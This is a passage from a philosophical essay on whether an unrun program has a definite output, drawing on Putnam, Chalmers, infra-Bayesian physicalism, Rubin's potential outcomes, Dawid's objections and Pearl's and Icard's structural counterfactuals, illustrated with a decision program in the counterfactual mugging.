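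Hilary Putnam had proved in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object exposed to its surroundings goes through the states of every finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. By the same reasoning, a rock warming in the sun goes through the states of the three-step version of D (add one, double, subtract one), which are 1, 2, 4 and 3 on "tails" and 0, 1, 2 and 1 on "heads".

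| Time | Temperature of the rock | Labels for a run on "tails" | Labels for a run on "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 14.1 °C | 1 | 0 |
| 12:01 | 14.2 °C | 2 | 1 |
| 12:02 | 14.3 °C | 4 | 2 |
| 12:03 | 14.4 °C | 3 | 1 |

In the last column, the label 1 covers two temperatures, so it means "14.2 °C or 14.4 °C". Putnam allowed such either-or states. With these labels, the rock runs D on "tails" and pays, and in the same three minutes it also runs D on "heads" and refuses. The only requirement is that the rock never returns to exactly the same state, and a real object has so many atoms that it easily meets this.

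John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the wall's molecules has the right structure. He concluded that computation is not part of physics and exists only relative to an observer. If he and Putnam are right, there are no l-zombies, because any rock runs any program that halts. The case of program D would also be impossible, because it requires that nobody and nothing ever runs D on "tails".

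David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the labels cover only what did happen. To run a program, a system must also be one that would have gone through the right states if it had started differently. On the input 5, the three-step program goes through 5, 6, 12 and 11. No temperature of the rock stands for 5, and nothing about the rock would have taken it through the states that follow. Chalmers found that this condition is not quite enough, because an object containing a clock and a dial can meet it for automata whose states have no internal structure. So he added that the states must have parts, as a computer's memory does, and that each part must correspond to a separate part of the object.

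In the counterfactual mugging, suppose the coin lands heads and a machine runs D on "heads". On Chalmers's account, the machine is running D, and not some other program that also refuses on heads, partly because it would have returned "pay" on "tails". So there is a fact about what the machine would have returned on the input it never received. But we cannot use that fact to define D's output on "tails" independently of the value D's rules assign. We count a machine as running D only if it would return what those rules assign, so it is trivially true that a machine running D would do so.

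### Parts that never move

Chalmers's condition gives a role to parts of a machine that do nothing. Tim Maudlin had already found a difficulty with this in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). Suppose a program produces consciousness when a machine runs it, and one such run is recorded. Maudlin describes a simple device with water troughs that goes through the recorded steps in order whatever the input, so it isn't running the program. He then adds spare machinery that would take over if the input were different. This machinery never moves on the actual input, but with it attached, the device meets the condition for running the program. If someone jams the spare parts, the device no longer meets the condition, although everything that moves during the run moves exactly as before.

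Maudlin argued against the idea that running the right program is enough for consciousness. It seems odd that a person's experience should depend on whether some motionless part nearby is jammed. This complicates the idea of an l-zombie, a program that would become conscious as soon as somebody ran it, because running a program turns out to involve more than the activity that takes place.

Maudlin's argument is much weaker against claims about what a machine would have returned than against claims about consciousness. A smoke alarm that has never gone off is in working order only if its idle parts are sound, and nobody finds that mysterious. Someone could accept everything Maudlin says about consciousness and still hold that the machine with working spare parts would have returned "pay" and the jammed one would not.

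### One gate, two functions

Even if we know what a device would do on every input, we may not know which function it computes. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe an electronic gate with two input channels and one output channel. The output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) if both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise. If high stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If low stands for "true", it computes "or", since its output is then true whenever either input is. The gate would produce the same voltages under both descriptions, so we cannot use Chalmers's condition to choose between them.

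Some functions do not have this problem. If we swap true and false throughout the table for "not", we get "not" again. Relabelling also cannot change the function of a circuit built only from components of this type. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst has proposed identifying the function with the voltages themselves, which removes the ambiguity in every case. But then an electrical "and" gate and one that uses water pressure would compute different functions, which Fresco and colleagues find implausible.

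They regard Putnam's conclusion as implausible too. In their view, a list of a system's physical inputs and outputs is a hypothesis that has to meet ordinary scientific standards, so it cannot be made up to suit a favoured program. That still leaves the choice of labels open, but they suggest that neighbouring structures may narrow it down. This works well for decision procedures, because an action has effects outside the machine that limit what we can sensibly call it. Suppose D's output wire goes high and opens a cash drawer containing $100. We could relabel high as "refuse", but the money would still change hands.

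### MacAskill's two calculators

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) used this sort of indeterminacy against functional decision theory, which tells an agent to consider what would follow if its algorithm returned something else. To apply the theory, the agent must know where else that algorithm is running. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that there is often no fact about this. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

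If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If a minus sign marks positive numbers there, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks no further fact could settle which algorithm the foreign calculator runs, because there are only two physical processes. He draws the same conclusion about a predictor who simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem. Whether the predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on how the simulation's symbols are interpreted. The agent should take one box if the predictor has run that algorithm, and both if it has run something else.

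A commenter under the critique replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their states match one for one, and that nothing more is needed. If the agent's simulation speaks French and outputs "une boîte" when the agent would say "one box", the agent can translate. The simulation may weigh less than the agent or use less power, but neither affects the prize. This reply seems right about the calculators. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box after some outputs and not after others, which determines which outputs count as "one box", much as the cash drawer does for "pay".

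MacAskill's other argument is harder to answer. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to program states, and there are usually many such mappings, so a single process may run a great many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm state for state. If the agent then supposed that its algorithm returned a different output, it would also have to suppose that the economy was different, even though the economy has nothing to do with the choice between boxes.

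Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, accepted in the comments that the indeterminacy is a big challenge. He agreed that a satisfactory account must not imply that every process runs many different algorithms, and called this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. But he thought other people need one too, because anyone who believes that suffering depends on what an organism's brain computes is already committed to there being a fact about which computations are taking place.

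In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, one participant wrote that an agent following functional decision theory would have to recognise its own function even inside a simulation of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The participant did not claim to know how to identify such cases in general.

The foreign calculator needs a much simpler translation than the rock does. "Reverse the sign" is a short instruction that translates every answer the calculator could give, and we can write it down before anyone presses a key. We can write the labels for the rock only after we have worked out the run ourselves, and they are as long as the record of that run. This suggests counting a system as running a program only if the translation is much simpler than the computation. MacAskill could fairly ask how much simpler it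 has to be, since a small change in the threshold might switch the recommendation from one box to two.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Alex Appel have tried to state mathematically which programs a universe runs. Filan (2022) interviewed Kosoy about the theory soon after it appeared, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The theory is mainly meant to explain how an agent should learn about a universe it is part of. Such an agent needs to find itself in its own picture of the world, and it can do this by working out which inputs the universe runs the agent's program on.

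The theory begins with a set of programs, R, and a set of possible outputs, Σ. A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program, and Γ = Σ^R is the set of all computational universes. Only one of them is mathematically correct, but the agent doesn't know which. If the only program is D on the input "tails", Γ has two members, "D pays" and "D refuses". Φ is the set of possible physical states. A hypothesis is a joint belief about Γ and Φ, so it can represent the physical world as being different if a program had a different output.

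An operation called the bridge transform then adds a third item, a subset α of Γ containing the computational universes that the physical facts leave open, including the true one. If every member of α gives D the same output, the physical world contains the information about what D returns, and the universe counts as running D. If α contains both "D pays" and "D refuses", the universe does not count as running D. Roughly, the transform admits a set α if we could replace the true computational universe with any other member of α, keep the physical state the same, and still have a combination that the hypothesis allows.

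Kosoy and Appel work out the case where one program has two possible outputs and the agent has no idea which is right. Each output gives a probability distribution over physical states. The greatest probability that the universe is not running the program equals the overlap between the two distributions.

We can apply this to the counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed heads. Suppose the predictor judges D correctly 90% of the time.

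| | D("tails") = "pay" | D("tails") = "refuse" | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the predictor pays $10,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the predictor pays nothing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the universe runs D on "tails" with a probability of at least 0.8. With a predictor who guesses at random, the overlap is 1, and the universe may not run D on "tails". With a perfect predictor, the overlap is 0, and the universe certainly runs it.

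The last result holds even if the predictor found the answer by proving a theorem about D's instructions and never carried them out. So "run" is much broader here than its ordinary sense of carrying out instructions step by step. In this broader sense, a perfect predictor can never pay out based on an unrun program, because the payment shows what the program returns.

The same test works for the rock and the foreign calculator without our having to decide on labels. The rock would warm up the same way whatever D returned, so the overlap is 1. The foreign calculator's display depends on the sum just as the ordinary one's does, so both calculators run the addition, whatever the minus sign means.

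But these verdicts depend on the agent's ignorance. Kosoy says that we can meaningfully ask whether the universe is running a program only if we are uncertain about its result, since the answer would always be yes for a program that computes 2 + 2. Ordinary probabilities are not enough to express this uncertainty, because with them the bridge transform implies that more or less every program is always running. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory therefore uses a set of probability distributions instead of one and evaluates a policy by its worst case in the set. This avoids Putnam's conclusion, but whether a universe runs D depends partly on what somebody believes about D.

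Also, the bridge transform can show that the universe runs a given program, but not that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel explain that a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on further programs. So nobody could use the theory to show that a given program is an l-zombie.

This one-sidedness also restricts what an agent can want. In the theory, running more programs can never make an outcome worse. The destruction of everything is therefore the worst possible outcome, and for a selfish agent nothing is worse than death. Many people can imagine worlds that are worse than no world at all, and Kosoy and Appel admit that such preferences seem coherent. They think the most plausible explanation is that humans are not perfect physicalists. A year later Kosoy still considered this restriction the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew of required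 accepting something strange.

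## Potential outcomes in statistics, applied to programs

The LessWrong commenter appealed to potential outcomes, whose definition is exact enough to try on program D. But it defines neither a value nor a produced output.

### Two yields for every plot

*For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis* (Rubin, 2008) credits the formal definition of potential outcomes to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. In 1923, Neyman gave each plot in a field experiment a separate yield for every treatment it might receive. Statisticians used this notation only for randomised experiments until Rubin extended it to other studies in 1974. The potential outcomes approach has since become the dominant approach to causation in biostatistics, according to *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019).

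In Rubin's version, a unit is a physical object at a particular place and time, such as a plot of land in one growing season. A treatment is something an experimenter can give to the unit or withhold from it, such as a new fertiliser. Each unit has two potential outcomes at a fixed later date, Y(1) if it gets the treatment and Y(0) if it doesn't. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the comparison between the two, usually Y(1) − Y(0).

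Let W be 1 if the unit receives the treatment and 0 if it doesn't. The observed result is then

> Y(observed) = W × Y(1) + (1 − W) × Y(0).

The second term vanishes when W is 1, leaving Y(1), and the first vanishes when W is 0, leaving Y(0). So the observed result equals the potential outcome under the treatment the unit received, a rule statisticians call consistency.

Two potential outcomes per plot are enough only if plots do not interfere with one another and no treatment has hidden versions. Together, these conditions are called the "stable unit treatment value assumption". If fertiliser washes downhill, a plot's yield also depends on what its neighbours receive, and in a field of four plots each one would need 2⁴ = 16 potential outcomes. If the new fertiliser comes in a strong mix and a weak one, Y(1) could stand for two different yields.

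Even then, nobody can see the whole table, because it is impossible to observe both potential outcomes on the same unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend that same year on the standard one.

The table below shows the yields of four plots in bushels. Y(0) is a plot's yield with the old fertiliser, and Y(1) is its yield with the new one. The experimenter drew lots to decide which plots would get the new fertiliser, and the North and South plots got it.

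| Plot | Old fertiliser, Y(0) | New fertiliser, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 (unseen) | 26 | +6 (unseen) |
| East | 24 | 28 (unseen) | +4 (unseen) |
| South | 30 (unseen) | 28 | −2 (unseen) |
| West | 26 | 30 (unseen) | +4 (unseen) |
| Average of all four | 25 (unseen) | 28 (unseen) | +3 (unseen) |

The plots with the new fertiliser yield 27 bushels on average and the others yield 25, so the experimenter estimates an effect of 2 bushels. The true average effect is 3. The random draw could have assigned the new fertiliser to any of six pairs of plots, giving estimates of −1, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. None of these is correct, but their average is exactly 3. In an experiment with many plots, the estimate from a single draw is usually close to the true average effect.

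This works because drawing lots makes the choice of treatment independent of the potential outcomes. A farmer who gave the new fertiliser to the two poorest plots, North and East, would get the estimate of −1 and might conclude that it does harm. But random assignment recovers only the average effect, so it would not tell the farmer that the new fertiliser is bad for South.

### Running or not running as the treatment

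Program D, the decision procedure from the counterfactual mugging, returns "refuse" on "heads" and "pay" on "tails". Suppose the unit is a laptop with D stored on it, the treatment is running D on "tails" at noon, and the outcome is whatever the laptop has displayed by one o'clock. Then Y(run) = "pay" and Y(not run) = nothing. If nobody runs D, the observed outcome is Y(not run).

In the opening dispute, the commenter who said that an unrun procedure has no output was talking about the observed result. The commenter's phrase "something that would be the output if you ran it" refers to Y(run), which is a fact about the laptop whether or not anyone runs D. Garrabrant meant D("tails"), which does not depend on the laptop. The two values differ if a fault in the laptop turns "pay" into "refuse".

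| If nobody runs D | Sound laptop | Faulty laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Observed result | Nothing | Nothing |
| Potential outcome, Y(run) | "pay" | "refuse" |
| Value, D("tails") | "pay" | "pay" |

A potential outcome also depends on when it is measured, because Rubin defines it at a particular later time. A program that needs two hours to reach "pay" has the potential outcome "nothing" after one hour, the same as a program that runs forever. In Garrabrant's own example, no laptop could reach the googolth digit of pi in any realistic time, so the laptop would display nothing whether or not anyone ran the program, even though the program has a value. Potential outcomes therefore support Garrabrant's view only for programs that a machine could finish by the time of measurement.

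The ban on hidden versions of a treatment causes a further difficulty, because "running D" could mean running it on a full battery or a failing one. A statistician would want to know which before writing down a single Y(run). The rules of D do not mention batteries, so its value can be defined without this detail.

### Inputs as the treatments

For decision theory, it is more useful to let the inputs be the treatments. D runs in either case, but it receives "heads" under one treatment and "tails" under the other. Its potential outcomes are Y(heads) = "refuse" and Y(tails) = "pay", which together form the function D computes, its policy. Changing the treatment means reading a different cell in the same row, which doesn't require the impossible supposition that D has a different row.

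The four possible rows match a classification that statisticians use for drug trials in which people may ignore their instructions. "Tails" corresponds to being offered the drug, and "pay" to taking it. Lin (2024) explains the classification for philosophers in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*.

| On "heads" | On "tails" | Counterpart in a drug trial |
|---|---|---|
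| Refuse | Pay | Complier: takes the drug only if offered it |
| Pay | Refuse | Defier: takes the drug only if not offered it |
| Pay | Pay | Always-taker |
| Refuse | Refuse | Never-taker |

Suppose the coin lands heads and the program refuses. It must be either a complier or a never-taker, and in the counterfactual mugging Omega gives $10,000 to the complier and nothing to the never-taker. Both refuse on heads, so Omega's decision depends entirely on whether the program would have paid on tails, which nobody has observed.

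Random assignment gives only limited help here. Imagine 1,000 different programs, each run only once. Half, chosen by lot, receive "tails", and 60% of these pay. The other half receive "heads", and 10% of these pay. If there are no defiers, we can estimate that 10% of all the programs are always-takers, 50% are compliers and 40% are never-takers. Of the programs that refuse on "heads", 50 in every 90, or about 56%, would have paid on "tails". An Omega with no other information would do little better than guessing. To be reliable, it needs information about the particular program, not just an average over many programs.

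### Copies and reruns

Holland thought causal knowledge was possible despite the fundamental problem. If the unit is a room and the treatment is flicking the light switch, most people would say they can learn both outcomes by flicking it on and off. This assumes that the response does not depend on when they try it (temporal stability) and that the first trial leaves the room unchanged for the second (causal transience). Laboratory scientists often rely instead on unit homogeneity, the assumption that two carefully prepared specimens would respond alike. Holland stressed that nobody can fully test these assumptions.

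Unlike with a plot of land, we can fill in both cells for a deterministic program. We can save a copy of D and its memory, run it on "heads", restore the copy, and run it on "tails", or we can give one input to each of two identical copies. D's rules assign the same value to a given input at any time and in every identical copy, so Holland's assumptions about these values follow from what a deterministic program is. They are still assumptions about the laptops that run D, because a component may fail between one run and the next.

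The method also needs a complete record of the starting state. Suppose a program logs earlier questions and treats a second question differently. Without a copy from before the first run, nobody can try the other input from the same state. A program that consults a thermometer is just as hard to rerun if nobody recorded the reading. In these cases the rules may still determine what the program would have returned, but the information needed to work it out is lost. People are harder still, since nobody can restore a person to their state before they made a choice.

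If we fill in D's cell for "tails" by running D on "tails", D is no longer a program that is never run. But we still learn from the result what the value was beforehand, because running D does not alter its rules. We cannot use next year's harvest to learn what an untried fertiliser would have done last year, because the weather and the soil will have changed.

### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid criticized potential outcomes in a 2000 article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Rubin's table of potential outcomes gives each unit a fixed response to a treatment it never receives, and no observation can show how a unit's two responses are related. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that Dawid called the table a "metaphysical array".

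Two imaginary towns show what is at stake. In both, doctors run a large randomised trial of a drug.

| | Ashford | Burton |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the patients | Recover only with the drug | Recover with or without it |
| The other half | Recover only without the drug | Never recover |
| Recovery rate with the drug | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery rate without the drug | 50% | 50% |
| A patient took the drug and recovered. What would have happened without it? | No recovery | Recovery |

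The trials in the two towns would give the same results, however many patients took part. Yet the drug saved every patient in Ashford who took it and recovered, while in Burton it made no difference to anyone. In Dawid's view, nothing in the data reflects this difference, so any conclusion drawn from it relies on an assumption that no experiment could test.

Dawid also rejected the determinism behind the table. The idea that a patient's characteristics fix exactly how they would respond to each treatment is a form of Laplacian determinism, the doctrine that the present state of the world fixes everything that follows. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez described this doctrine as "out of favour as a general scientific or philosophical principle" in a 2012 paper, quoted in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025). In an interview, *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says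 "I don't regard the future as determined", particularly when his own actions may affect it.

In the same interview Dawid separates hypotheticals from counterfactuals. A doctor deciding whether to give a patient a drug can forecast whether she will recover if she takes it and whether she will recover if she doesn't. The doctor can choose by comparing the two forecasts, without knowing how the two outcomes are related in one patient. Once the patient has taken the drug and recovered, asking whether she would have recovered without it is a counterfactual question, the kind Dawid distrusts. Shpitser (2022), in a comment on Dawid's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, explains that Dawid's own approach uses graphs, interventions and decision nodes and avoids counterfactual quantities altogether.

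The argument continues. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call a recent proposal for choosing treatments, made by Judea Pearl and others, "dangerously misguided".

### Replies, and outcomes that involve chance

*A First Course in Causal Inference* accepts Dawid's objection to claims about the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes, but rejects it for claims about each outcome separately. If someone claims that half of Ashford's patients would recover with the drug, a randomised trial can refute the claim. The table therefore has testable consequences, though not everything in it is testable. This reply seems sound, but it does not help with questions about a particular patient who has already recovered.

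Pearl (2000), who derives potential outcomes from the equations of a causal model, published a reply, *Comment*, alongside Dawid's article. He points to Ohm's law, under which the ratio of voltage to current in a resistor is the same for all currents, including those nobody has tried yet. Scientists routinely rely on such claims. The comparison works well for resistors, because anyone can try another current later and because one measurement of the resistance determines all the other responses. For patients, there is usually no law as good as Ohm's. A program's text plays a similar role to the law, because it determines the response to every input on which the program halts.

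Another reply is to keep the counterfactuals but give up determinism. James Robins and Sander Greenland, who also commented on Dawid's article, considered a version in which each treatment gives a unit only a probability of each outcome. Beckers reports that they assumed the outcomes under different treatments are independent once the model includes all the relevant causes. Dawid had briefly suggested the same assumption.

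Beckers illustrates the idea with an example that Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil published in 2025. In a game of Russian roulette, a player must spin and fire either a gun with six chambers or a gun with seven. Each gun contains one bullet, so the risk of death is 1/6 with the smaller gun and 1/7 with the larger one. Suppose the player chooses the smaller gun and dies. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, the chance that the player would have survived with the larger gun is 6/7. But the two risks are also compatible with a table in which everyone who would die with the larger gun would also die with the smaller one. In that case, the chance is only (1/6 − 1/7) ÷ 1/6 = 1/7. Repeating the game could not show which figure is right, because each player fires only one gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil assume independence whether the spin is truly random or merely unpredictable.

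Beckers turns this assumption into a general definition for models that contain every cause of every outcome and only variables that stand for real properties. He argues that in such a model, any link between what happened and what would have happened under another treatment would have no basis in reality. His definition gives every such counterfactual a definite probability. But Beckers concedes that the independence is an artefact of the representation, so Dawid could reply that 6/7 is a sensible convention rather than a discovery about the dead player.

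### Must one of the two conditionals be true?

Philosophers had already debated the same issue as a question of logic. Conditional excluded middle is the principle that, for any A and B, either B would be true if A were true, or B would be false if A were true. Lin points out that this principle is built into Rubin's table. He pictures each unseen cell as a face-down card with "cured" or "not cured" already written on it.

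Robert Stalnaker accepted the principle in 1968. He held that "if A were true, B would be true" is correct if B is true in the one possible world most like ours among those where A is true. B is either true or false in that world, so either this conditional or "if A were true, B would be false" must hold. David Lewis objected in 1973 that there may not be just one such world. If nobody ever tosses a certain fair coin, a world where it lands heads seems no further from ours than one where it lands tails. Lewis required B to be true in all the closest worlds, which makes both conditionals about the coin false. Stalnaker later answered that one of them is true but that it is indeterminate which.

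Lewis's side can also argue from chance. Suppose a patient would have had an 80% chance of being cured if given the drug. Then the patient could have been cured, but could also not have been. The possibility of failure contradicts "the patient would have been cured", and the possibility of success contradicts "the patient would not have been cured". Both conditionals are therefore false, so the principle fails.

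Lin finds an argument for conditional excluded middle in work that earned Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens half of the 2021 Nobel prize in economics. Suppose that among people offered a drug, 60% take it and 50% are cured, while among people not offered it, 10% take it and 40% are cured. If there are no defiers (people who would take the drug only if not offered it), and the offer affects health only by leading people to take the drug, then the drug's average effect on compliers (people who would take it only if offered it) is (50% − 40%) ÷ (60% − 10%), or 20 percentage points. The usual proof assumes that everyone is a complier, a defier, an always-taker or a never-taker. This requires a fact about what each person would do with and without an offer, so a successful piece of science seems to depend on conditional excluded middle.

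Lin then shows how to do without it. He replaces each card with a shuffled deck, in which 80% of the cards might be marked "cured", and one card is drawn when the patient takes the drug. Each person now has only a chance of taking the drug and a chance of recovering. The same calculation still gives 20 percentage points, but the figure is now an average that gives more weight to people whose chance of taking the drug is more strongly influenced by an offer. The economists' method works equally well on either reading, so its success does not favour Stalnaker over Lewis.

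D's rules allow only one result on "tails", so if laptops never made errors, "if D ran on 'tails', it would return 'pay'" should be true on both accounts. But real laptops have a small chance of error. If a cosmic ray could have changed the result, the argument from chance implies that the sentence is false of this laptop. The philosopher Alan Hájek accepts consequences of this kind in his manuscript *Most Counterfactuals Are False*. We can avoid this by saying "if D ran on 'tails' without error, it would return 'pay'", which leaves no room for chance, but we have then said no more than D("tails") = "pay".

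A program that never halts would return neither "pay" nor "refuse". Conditional excluded middle still holds, because it is true that the program would not return "pay". But a table of its potential outputs must allow "nothing" as an entry, alongside "pay" and "refuse".

### How far determinism answers Dawid

Much of Dawid's case does not apply to deterministic programs. He objected to assuming, without evidence, that every patient's response is fixed in advance. We don't have to assume this about D, because its text determines what it does on each input. Beckers similarly lists computer programs among the systems for which we can hope to have a complete causal model, because we built them. The pairing of outcomes also becomes testable. If Ashford and Burton were populations of programs, we could run copies of each program on both inputs and find out which town we were in. The independence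 assumption becomes harmless too, because an outcome with probability 1 is independent of everything.

However, whether a description of a program is deterministic depends on how much of the program it includes. Suppose a program returns whatever number from 1 to 100 a hidden counter shows, and an observer records only whether the counter is above 40. If all readings are equally likely and the counter is at 40 or below, the observer can say only that each number from 1 to 40 has a 1 in 40 chance of being the output. The observer's model is therefore probabilistic even though the program is deterministic. Beckers argues that in such cases we cannot always restore determinism by adding real variables to the model, and that we have to replace the coarse variable with a finer one. Dawid's doubts about single cases therefore return for a predictor who knows D only through a few broad traits, even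 though D itself involves no chance.

The answer also does not extend from D's values to every machine that runs D. If we test a laptop later, we have to assume it has not changed since. In practice this is a safe assumption about a good laptop, and much safer than it would be about a patient.

Neyman and Rubin start with a full table and ask how much of it an experiment can recover. Statistics therefore does not explain why an unseen cell has a value. We fill in D's table from the rules, so the table cannot be the reason D has a value on "tails". If a program would take longer to run than the universe can provide, we cannot rerun it either. The case for its having a value then rests on the arguments about numbers and finite records, and statistics has no replacement for them if someone rejects them.

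## Counterfactual outputs defined by changing a program

Rubin's table has a cell for what each unit would do under each treatment, but no method for working out the unseen cells. Judea Pearl's theory derives them from equations. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, starts with a model M that contains some background variables, some other variables, and an equation for each of the others. Once we know the background facts, u, the equations determine everything else. The sentence "Y would be y had X been x in situation u" then has an exact definition:

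> Y_x(u) = the value of Y in the model M_x when the background facts are u.

Here M_x is the model we get from M by replacing the equation for X with X = x. The other equations and the background facts stay the same. Statisticians write the same quantity as Y(x) and let u stand for the unit.

A model of this kind is a short program if its equations never make a variable depend on itself. Each equation becomes a line that sets one variable, and the background facts become the input. The lines run in an order that sets every variable before another line uses it. We replace an equation by editing its line.

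### Three changes to a five-line program

The following version of D does some arithmetic before it answers.

1. asked = 1 if the coin is "tails", otherwise 0
2. cost = 50 × asked
3. prize = 5,000 × asked
4. margin = prize − cost
5. answer = "pay" if margin is above 0, otherwise "refuse"

The 50 and 5,000 are half the $100 payment and half the $10,000 prize, because before the toss each has an even chance of coming up. Suppose the coin lands heads and a machine runs D. The table shows that run, followed by three runs that never take place.

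| | coin | asked | cost | prize | margin | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| New input | tails | 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 4,950 | pay |
| New input, prize forced to 0 | tails | 1 | 50 | 0 | −50 | refuse |
| New input, answer overwritten | tails | 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 4,950 | refuse |

Changing the input doesn't change any of the program's five lines, so the result is D("tails"). In the counterfactual mugging, Omega has to predict this output correctly.

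Forcing the prize to 0 makes D refuse, which shows that D pays because of the prize. This is a fact about D's workings, and we could not have learned it from D's policy, because no input makes "asked" 1 and "prize" 0 at the same time. A one-line program that returns "pay" on "tails" and "refuse" on "heads" has the same policy as D, but it contains no prize to change.

We learn nothing about D by overwriting its answer, because the margin is still 4,950 and we get back whatever we put in. The change is useful for asking what would happen outside the program if the machine calculated as usual and then delivered "refuse", such as whether $100 would change hands. Causal decision theorists ask this sort of question about actions. Asking it is different from supposing that D's own rules assign "refuse" to "tails", which is impossible.

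The structural definition avoids impossible suppositions because an edited program is a different program. For example, D with a new third line returns "refuse" on "tails". The definition therefore turns each counterfactual about D into an ordinary fact about what some program returns. That program is D itself only when the counterfactual changes just the input.

### Forcing a variable and observing it

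If we see that "prize" is 0 in a run of D, we can infer that the coin landed heads, but if we force "prize" to 0, we learn nothing about the coin, which still has an even chance of having landed tails. Pearl uses this difference to explain a well-known pair of sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because they know that Kennedy was killed and hold that fact fixed. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because to judge it they have to change what Oswald did and work out what would have happened afterward.

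Editing an equation also replaces the notion of similarity between worlds that Stalnaker and Lewis relied on. Kit Fine raised a problem for similarity in 1975. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started. Yet a world where somebody had disconnected the switch and nothing happened looks much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war does. Pearl answers that pressing the button does not require disconnecting the switch, so the smallest change to the model leaves the switch connected. In the same way, when we force D's prize to 0, we must not also edit line 5 to restore the usual answer.

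### Reading causal structure off a program

Pearl's models describe parts of the world, and the programs above are a convenient way to write them down. In *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Icard proposed starting instead with any program and deriving a causal model from it. He argued that this recovers the element of simulation that structural models had lost. People seem to predict by running a simulation in their heads, whereas structural equations, in his words, "do not simulate; they describe".

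Icard's programs start with values for a set of variables, change them step by step, and may halt. To intervene on a variable, we set it at the start and then ignore every later instruction to change it. One variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first can change the second while we hold all the other variables fixed. By this test, "margin" is a direct cause of D's answer and the coin is not, because the coin makes no difference to the answer once we hold the margin at 4,950.

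This is easy to check for a five-line program, but Icard proved that no method gives the right answer for every program. A search through all pairs of interventions will eventually find a direct cause if there is one, but if there isn't, the search may go on forever.

### Loops

In D, each variable has one line, so holding a variable fixed has the same effect as editing its line. Programs with loops may set the same variable thousands of times, and then it matters that an intervention lasts for the whole run. For example, a loop that adds one to a counter until the counter reaches ten never ends if we hold the counter at 0. An intervention can also make a program halt. A program that starts a total at zero and adds one until the total is negative runs forever, but it stops at once if we hold the total at −1.

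An intervention that holds the step counter at 0 removes the time limit that guaranteed an output for D. If the rest of the program finishes without the limit, the altered program still returns an output. Otherwise it runs forever and never returns one. So a proof that a program halts on every input doesn't show that it halts under every intervention.

Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, count "if A were true, B would be true" as correct if B holds at the end of every halting run in which A is forced to be true. When no run halts, this condition is met trivially, so "it would return 'pay'" and "it would return 'refuse'" are both correct. Icard had earlier required the program to halt with B true, which makes both sentences false. That requirement is closer to what people usually mean when they ask for an output. Ibeling and Icard can also express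 it, as the claim that at least one run halts with B true.

Two of their axioms correspond to properties of programs. For a program that makes no arbitrary choices, if one halting run ends with B, then every halting run does. This implies conditional excluded middle, the principle Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about. For a program that halts under every input and intervention, a conditional and its opposite cannot both be correct. D without its loops has both properties, so exactly one of "it would pay" and "it would not pay" holds under any change to it.

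### A law of conditionals that fails

Stalnaker, Lewis and Pearl would all accept the inference from "if A were true, B and C would both be true" to "if A and B were true, C would be true". Logicians call this inference cautious monotonicity. Ibeling and Icard use an example about neighbours to show that it fails for programs.

Bea and Cam would each want to help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already helping. Each checks once whether the other is there and, if not, gets ready and goes without checking again. In Icard's four-line program for this, nobody is initially in trouble, planning anything or helping.

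1. If Alf is in trouble and Cam isn't helping, Bea plans to help.
2. If Alf is in trouble and Bea isn't helping, Cam plans to help.
3. Bea helps if she has planned to.
4. Cam helps if Cam has planned to.

If we force Alf to be in trouble, both neighbours make plans and both help. If we force Alf to be in trouble and Bea to be helping, Bea is already there when line 2 runs, so Cam makes no plan and stays at home. Therefore "if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would help" is true, but "if Alf were in trouble and Bea were helping, Cam would help" is false.

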